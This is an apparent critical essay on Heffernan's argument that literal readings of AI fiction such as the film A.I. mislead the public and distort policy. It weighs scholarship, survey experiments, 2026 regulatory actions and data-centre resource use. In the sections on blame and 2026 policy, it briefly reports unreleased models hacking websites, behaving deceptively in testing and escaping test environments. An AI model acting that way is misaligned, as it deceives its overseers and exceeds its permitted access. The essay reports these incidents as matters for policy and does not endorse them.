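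The film opens after rising seas have drowned New York, Amsterdam and Venice. Rich countries restrict births and rely on robots, which don't eat. Professor Hobby, the head of Cybertronics, has lost his son and proposes a robot child that can love, for a "completely new market". The company searches its employees' private data for a suitable family and picks Henry and Monica Swinton, whose sick son Martin lies in a cryogenic tank. Monica permanently activates the attachment program in their robot, David. Martin then recovers, but he nearly drowns in an accident involving David, and Henry wants David destroyed. Monica abandons David in the woods instead.

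Monica has read David *Pinocchio*, in which a fairy helps a puppet become a boy, so he goes looking for the Blue Fairy. Hobby lures him back to headquarters, where David finds rows of identical Davids in boxes. He ends up underwater at Coney Island, praying to a statue of the fairy. Two thousand years later, advanced robots dig him out of the ice. They can't make him a boy, but they give him one simulated day with Monica.

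Heffernan (2018) compares David in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* to the roboticists who advised Kubrick, because they too believe a story about a made thing coming to life. In her reading, Hobby is the businessman who profits from that belief. Her best evidence is the fairy-tale paintings behind Henry and a doctor when Henry asks about miracle cures for Martin. The most prominent is *The Emperor's New Clothes*. The flood supports the same reading, since Hobby boasts of how far the company has come while sitting in a drowned city.

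Heffernan offers a second reading, in which the robots are an underclass. Hunters round up "illegal" robots and take them to a "Flesh Fair", where a crowd cheers as they are burned and torn apart. The scenes remind Heffernan of lynchings and the Holocaust. The two readings conflict, because the fair works as an image of persecution only if the audience treats the robots' suffering as real, while the satire on the industry needs that suffering to be a performance. A fable can contain both readings, and Heffernan would probably say that this is what makes it fiction, but it also means that the film doesn't straightforwardly support her argument.

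The evidence that Kubrick had become a sceptic is also thin. Heffernan raises his scepticism as a question in the body of her essay, though the abstract is more confident. She quotes Aldiss as saying that Kubrick always wanted three things in the film: global warming, the Blue Fairy and "the eventual triumph of the robots". Kubrick could have wanted triumphant robots in a fairy tale whether he had lost faith in superior machines or had read Moravec and liked his ideas.

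### Does David feel anything?

Heffernan writes, "We know David does not feel." She points to two scenes. In one, technicians clean spinach out of David's circuits and he tells Monica that it doesn't hurt. In the other, he lies at the bottom of a swimming pool with his eyes open while Martin struggles in his grip.

These scenes show that David feels no pain during a repair and doesn't panic underwater, but not that he feels no love or fear. Later he flies into a rage when he meets his double. Hermann, who shares Heffernan's dislike of literal readings, says that a robot of David's type "feels and needs love" once someone has activated it.

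A more basic problem is that a critic who says David can't feel because robots can't is reading the film literally. Whether David feels depends on the story, not on facts about real machines, just as a lion can talk in a fable even though real lions can't.

Heffernan's best reply is that she relies on the film itself, which keeps interrupting the audience's sympathy with reminders that David is a machine. She compares this to the way people cry over actors even though they know the actors are performing. This describes the experience of watching *A.I.* well, but it supports uncertainty about David more than it supports "we know". Her case against the company doesn't need that certainty. If David does suffer, Hobby is mass-producing and selling children who suffer, which is worse than selling elaborate dolls.

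### Using a film against an industry

Near the end of the film, the statue of the Blue Fairy shatters when David reaches it. Heffernan takes this as a reminder that "fiction remains fiction" and that no corporation can turn mecha into orga. But the filmmakers decided that David would stay a machine, just as Carlo Collodi decided that the puppet in his original story would become a boy. Neither ending is evidence about whether engineers will succeed.

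Heffernan could answer that she is using the film to interpret people's motives. In it, a man turns his grief into a product and ignores the water outside his window, and readers can check whether real executives behave like that. This is a fair use of fiction, and probably the best thing criticism can offer here. But the film is not evidence of what machines will be able to do, and Heffernan tends to move from claims about motives to claims about machines without saying so.

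The advanced robots at the end are also hard to fit with her argument, because they have outlived humanity, much as Moravec imagined. A viewer who took the film as a forecast would expect machines to surpass people. Heffernan treats these robots as a joke about Hollywood. They have the big heads and thin waists of film aliens, and they stage a "happy" ending for David, as a studio would. They have also failed to learn the meaning of existence from the humans they cloned. In her account, the catastrophe is ecological and involves no robot uprising.

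This reading is ingenious, but it means that Heffernan treats the floods as fact and the robots as fantasy. She does so because climate scientists have evidence and AI researchers, in her view, do not. That is a sensible way to decide which parts of a film to believe, but it depends entirely on evidence from outside the film. If evidence about powerful machines builds up, she should, by the same rule, take the robots more seriously.

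The rule also helps with an apparent contradiction. Heffernan told CAPAS that *A.I.* is "so prescient", although she had complained to Saint Mary's University about people who treat fiction as "prophetic". The floods were hardly a prophecy in 2001, since they were based on what scientists already said. She can reply that the film was prescient about a way of thinking, in which people dream of perfect technology during an ecological disaster. A novelist or director might well notice such a habit early, by watching people closely. But calling the film "prescient" still means that fiction got something right about the future, so she can object to such claims only when nobody has checked them.

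### Other views of what fiction is for

Hermann comes closest to Heffernan. She argues that the technology in a story serves the plot, so a film has a humanlike robot because the drama needs a character. *A.I.* is therefore about abandonment and cruelty, and is no use as an assessment of technology. Hermann is more relaxed than Heffernan about scientists taking inspiration from fiction or using it for thought experiments. She is most critical of science communication, such as a documentary on machine consciousness in which a child actor plays an AI trying to escape from a laboratory.

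Part of Hermann's case depends on how far real machines fall short of fictional ones, and that part is now dated. She quotes a House of Lords committee that warned in 2018 that popular culture might lead people to picture AI as a "highly intelligent, disembodied voice" that could help with all sorts of tasks. Today's voice assistants are fairly close to that. Her point about drama and metaphor would hold however good the machines became.

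Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed their 300 narratives because they think such stories influence developers, regulators and the public. Besides her complaint about the non-fiction, Heffernan objects that sorting the narratives into four broad categories loses each story's history. She has a point, since a heading such as "uprising" would group *R.U.R.* with *The Terminator* and leave out the play's factory. But a survey can at least begin to show what people in general fear, which a close reading of one film cannot. Hermann makes a sharper objection, to Cave and Dihal's statement that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect "the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann accepts this for science communication but is surely right to reject it for fiction, because it would rule out most of the stories worth reading.

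In *Do Metaphors Dream of Literal Sleep?* (2010), Seo-Young Chu argues that science fiction represents things that are real but hard to grasp, such as globalisation or financial derivatives, by giving readers an invented world they can picture. Heffernan objects only when Chu applies this theory to robots. Financial derivatives already exist but robots with feelings do not, so a story about such robots can't represent them in the same sense. Hermann adds a political concern about Chu's reading of the film *A.I.* as a step towards rights for robots. She thinks the debate over robot rights distracts from the people who label data and moderate violent content for low pay, mostly in poorer countries.

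Jill Lepore agrees with Heffernan that Silicon Valley reads science fiction badly, but she is more willing than Heffernan to treat the stories as warnings. She told Kane that some science fiction is "terrifyingly prescient", and her favourite example is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in separate cells and a machine provides for them until it breaks down and they die. Lepore uses the story to think about government by machines that belong to corporations, which she believes is already under construction. She reads it for who holds power, which a reader can do whether or not the machine is plausible.

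In *Artificial Humanities* (2025), Nina Beguš treats fiction as a practical guide for people who are building AI. Heffernan objects to treating fiction as a blueprint, but an engineer who reads *Pygmalion* to find out what goes wrong between a maker and a creation is interpreting the story. Heffernan told Johnston (2024), in *JHI Circle of Fellows Spotlight*, that she wants to revive "a productive tension between science and fiction". She would presumably ask who had hired the engineer, and whether the engineer was free to conclude from the story that the company shouldn't build the AI at all.

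## Does the confusion mislead the public and distort policy?

Heffernan subtitled her 2023 essay "How Literal Readings of Fiction are Damaging the World", and she makes four claims about the damage. She argues that people who fear rogue machines blame software for what companies do, and that this fear draws attention away from bias, surveillance, hidden labour and the concentration of wealth and power. She also thinks money spent on AI could have paid for proven climate measures. Finally, she thinks the fear is a displacement, a psychoanalytic term for moving anxiety from something a person cannot acknowledge to a substitute. In her view, the industry worries about machines because it cannot face the environmental damage it does.

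These claims need different evidence. Data centres could use too much water whether or not people fear robots, and people who fear robots for bad reasons could still pay attention to other problems.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Heffernan's main example is the open letter on extinction published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. She says the signatories warned that a superintelligent AI "might evolve, outsmart humans, and turn against us". But the letter is a single sentence that mentions neither superintelligence nor any other way AI might cause extinction. Heffernan takes that scenario from the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who told CBC News that an AI might conceal its goals, and from the center's website, which lists rogue AI as an example of a threat.

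She is probably right about what many signatories had in mind. But someone could sign that sentence because they feared a terrorist using AI to design a virus, which doesn't involve a machine with plans of its own.

Heffernan is also suspicious of the people who warn about AI. She notes that politicians around the world invited Sam Altman to discuss human extinction, and describes him as a "prepper" who has stockpiled gas masks, guns and gold and has taken funding from Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. The invitations support her point about who gets a hearing, but the stockpiling, if anything, suggests that his concern is sincere.

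### Who gets the blame when a machine misbehaves?

Heffernan writes that the industry points to rogue machines "in lieu of taking responsibility" for technology that corporations own. Hermann makes a similar point with the term "sociotechnical blindness", which she takes from Johnson and Verdicchio. The term means forgetting the people who design, run and monitor an AI system, so that the system seems to have developed without human help.

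Fiction is only one cause of that habit. In their research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) agree that decades of science fiction have reinforced it, but they also describe a classic experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and saw a pursuit and an escape. Grammar contributes too, because a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the software as a speaker.

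Whether the habit lets companies escape blame depends on what regulators and courts do. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic after unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make executives testify. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

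So the American authorities had heard plenty about machines acting on their own, and they still pursued the companies. This counts against the strong version of Heffernan's claim but doesn't refute it, because a subpoena is not a penalty, and a company might still tell a court that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

A machine can have agency while the company remains responsible for what it does, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite they never ordered. Heffernan tends to treat machine agency and company responsibility as incompatible. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people still set its objectives and decide where to use it.

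### Do films and robots shape what people believe?

Heffernan attributes the public's beliefs partly to a change in who speaks for science. In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow complained of a gulf between scientists and literary intellectuals and hoped the two would talk to each other. The literary agent John Brockman borrowed Snow's phrase "third culture" in the 1990s, but in Heffernan's telling, he wanted scientists and technology leaders to replace the literary intellectuals and take their ideas straight to the public without peer review. His Edge Foundation, along with *Wired* and TED talks, gave them an audience. Hans Moravec, one of Kubrick's advisers on *A.I.*, belonged to Brockman's circle. Heffernan quotes the critic Evgeny Morozov, who called the third culture a "perfect shield" for business activities conducted in the name of intellectual life.

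This plausibly explains how speculative ideas became famous, but an idea that skips peer review can still be right. The worry about AI also no longer depends on publicity outside academic journals, because Bengio and others made the case about extreme risks in the journal *Science* in 2024. Critics of the extinction warnings also write for magazines.

There is less evidence on what audiences made of this. Hermann cites a representative 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked people to name the best-known and most influential fictional AIs. The Terminator, R2-D2, the talking car KITT and Data from *Star Trek* were among the top answers, and nearly all the leading machines had human traits or superhuman powers. The survey shows which fictional AIs people know, but knowing them doesn't mean believing that real AI resembles them.

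Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories polarise opinion and distract the public from what the technology can currently do. One arts and humanities specialist said that the books of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" that make their scenarios easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make those scenarios the greatest risk. The specialists may well be right, but these are experts' opinions about the public, and the interviews did not measure what the public believes.

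Other scholars give fiction a smaller or more useful role. TechRadar interviewed Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, for *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, which blames the tendency to treat AI as human on several factors, including friendly film robots. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist, but argues that the public needs "evocative stories" as a way into a technical debate. To decide between Goode and Heffernan, researchers would have to show a film to one group of people but not another, then ask both groups some weeks later what real AI can do.

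Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, is the best-known machine to have gone on tour. Saudi Arabia made it a citizen in 2017, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel met it at an event in 2018. Hermann notes that its actions were limited and scripted. The philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh call the tour a "political choreography" that helped the market for social robots, according to Tampere University's summary of their work, *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance*.

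On its page *Sophia*, Hanson Robotics openly describes the robot as both a "human-crafted science fiction character" and a research platform. Its makers know they invented the character, so for them Sophia is not a myth in Frank Kermode's sense. The Saudi government may also have known and simply wanted the publicity. Sophia's career is good evidence that a firm can use a fictional character to reach heads of government, but it doesn't show whether Merkel or anyone watching formed a false belief.

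### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides experimental evidence on this claim. It reports three online surveys run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

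Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

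One result fits Heffernan's argument. In the second study, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third study, which was larger and better, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A small distraction effect is still possible.

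The experiment provides little evidence about the people Heffernan mostly has in mind. Reading five headlines is not like following years of news coverage, and participants can rate every risk highly without giving anything up, whereas legislators have limited hours and foundations have limited budgets. Researchers would have to track committee agendas, grants and newspaper space over time to see whether attention to present harms falls when attention to extinction rises. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of fiction, because participants read headlines, not novels.

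Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed how people respond.

People who worry about both kinds of harm refuse to choose between them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023), a former academic director of the Cambridge centre on existential risk that Heffernan criticises, responded to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about doomsday. He asked why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a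 similar position. It accepts that one worry sometimes crowds out another, but argues that people should generally assume it doesn't, and cites Hoes and Gilardi in support.

The best argument for this view is that many remedies are the same. Outside experts who can inspect a model can check it for both racial bias and deception. But some remedies address only one kind of problem. Testing whether a model might escape human control does nothing for a worker who labels violent images for low pay, so Heffernan can reasonably ask who is funding each remedy.

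### What governments did in 2026

The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that fear of rogue machines need not crowd out concern about consumer protection. Machines that hacked websites had drawn the agency's attention, but it also asked about privacy and advertising. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs a body that President Trump has named the Super Intelligence Force. Although the name could come from a comic, Curi reports that the body's first response to an incident at Anthropic was a rule requiring companies to report and fix such incidents immediately.

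The British case is more mixed. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

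Burnham's warning drew on advice from the government's AI Security Institute, not on fiction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute had told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. He also addressed a present problem, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had made possible, and promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The budget had already added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

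Even so, Heffernan would find things to object to. Burnham's announcement does not mention bias, surveillance, low-paid data work or electricity. Before speaking, he had consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Altman. In June his predecessor had warned, in the *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), that wealth and power might end up in fewer hands and that children might face a less safe world online. The difference between the two speeches is not good evidence that either government stopped addressing a present harm to deal with a future one. Britain changed prime ministers and suffered an attack in the five months between them, and an announcement about controlling AI is not a government's whole policy.

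Fiction still appears in the policy debate. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* opens with decades of screenwriters' tales and announces an era in which "science fiction meets science fact". Heffernan collects sentences like this. However, the case for the ban is that the makers of the most advanced systems may be unable to control them reliably, and that argument doesn't depend on the screenwriters' tales.

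Ed Finn, who founded a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, thinks the industry has misread its favourite stories. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) finds it hard to see how anyone could aspire to the world of *The Terminator*, or even that of the film *Her*. He writes, "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer." Drawing on Jill Lepore, he describes two convenient arguments, that AI is incredibly dangerous, so the companies warning about it must build it, and that it is ungovernable, so only they can regulate it.

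This explains how fear might distort policy better than simple distraction does, because it shows what the companies would gain. It also allows that the danger may be real. Finn begins with reports of models escaping their test environments and hacking other companies, and he doesn't treat those reports as fiction. By autumn 2026, though, governments were not accepting the conclusion that the industry should regulate itself. Burnham said elected governments must shape AI's future, and the FTC was demanding documents.

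### Data centres, water and money for the climate

Heffernan thinks investors and governments passed over cheap, proven measures, including bicycles, heat pumps, public transport, renewable energy and habitat restoration. Instead, she writes, venture capital backed "superintelligent" machines with help from taxpayers and the military. In her project description for CAPAS, she says that talk of existential risk has both distracted people from environmental destruction and contributed to it.

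Heffernan is right that AI uses a lot of resources, and the case has become stronger since she made it. Prospect's *The case against data centres is growing* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to more than double their electricity use by 2030. Inglesant's *The AI surge* (2026) reports that data centres take the largest share of the big AI companies' spending. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes a project in Utah that would draw about nine gigawatts at full capacity, twice as much electricity as the whole state now uses. It also reports stiff resistance from people who live near such projects, so fear of rogue machines has evidently not distracted them from the data centres being built.

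Her figure for water is less reliable. In 2022 she told Saint Mary's University that a typical data centre uses about 3 to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of around 50,000 people, and credited the number to a water research centre at Texas Tech University. The comparison with a city is plausible, at 60 to 100 gallons per person. But the climate blogger Lethal Heating Editor BDA (2026), in *The Double-Edged Algorithm*, gives 300,000 gallons a day for a typical large data centre, between a tenth and a seventeenth of Heffernan's figure. A blog is weak evidence against a university research centre, and water use varies enormously with a building's size and cooling system. Heffernan's number probably describes a very large, water-intensive site better than a typical one, so it shouldn't be used as an average without a better source.

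The claim that money went to AI *instead of* the climate is harder to support. Prospect reports that the world outside China added 124 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, and that developers plan 100 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2030. Solar panels produce perhaps a fifth of their capacity on average, so one year's panels would cover about a quarter of that demand if the data centres ran at full power. Investment in renewable energy clearly hasn't stopped, though AI will use a good part of the added power. To show that AI took money from the climate, Heffernan would need evidence that the people who funded AI would otherwise have paid for measures such as heat pumps. Venture capitalists might have funded other software instead.

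It is also odd to blame the extinction warnings for the building boom. Investors build data centres because they expect to make money. People who fear superintelligence often want companies to slow down or stop, and if governments followed their advice, the industry would need less electricity.

### Is the fear displaced guilt?

Heffernan accepts that some people in the industry raise the alarm cynically, but she argues that the sincere ones are displacing "disavowed knowledge" of the damage their industry does. As evidence, she cites an analogy she attributes to the industry, that a superintelligent machine would treat people as people have treated mountain gorillas. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that a cleverer machine would be good at manipulation. Heffernan thinks he sees violence and manipulation as signs of intelligence and projects them onto machines.

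The gorilla comparison is a problem for Heffernan's argument because anyone who uses it is openly saying that humans have driven other species towards extinction, so they have not hidden the knowledge from themselves. Heffernan could reply that blaming humanity in general is a good way to avoid blaming one's own company. That is possible, but it makes her claim harder to test, because both never mentioning environmental damage and mentioning it constantly would count as evidence for displacement.

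Researchers could test Heffernan's argument by comparing AI workers who avoid thinking about their industry's environmental damage with colleagues who discuss it freely. If she is right, the first group should fear rogue machines more, even when both groups know equally well what the machines can do. Researchers could also borrow Hoes and Gilardi's method and give some engineers a report on data centres before asking about rogue AI. The report might increase their fear by provoking the defence, or reduce it by making them face what they had been avoiding. Heffernan would have to say beforehand which result she expects, because otherwise either one could be taken as support for her argument.

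A simpler explanation is that people became more afraid as they saw machines misbehave. If so, fear should rise after incidents like those of 2026, including among people who don't work in the industry and have no reason to feel guilty about it. Burnham and the AI Security Institute fit this explanation better than Heffernan's. A few cases can't rule out displacement in someone like Hinton, but Heffernan offers no evidence about his state of mind beyond the warning itself.

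Critics can easily turn a psychological explanation like this one against the person who offers it. Trippenbach and colleagues list "mortality avoidance", the wish not to think about death, among the reasons people don't engage with warnings of extinction. A critic could use this to claim that Heffernan writes about water and e-waste because extinction is too frightening to think about. That would be unfair to her, because she gives reasons for what she believes. It would be unfair to dismiss the people who signed the statement in this way too, because they also give reasons.
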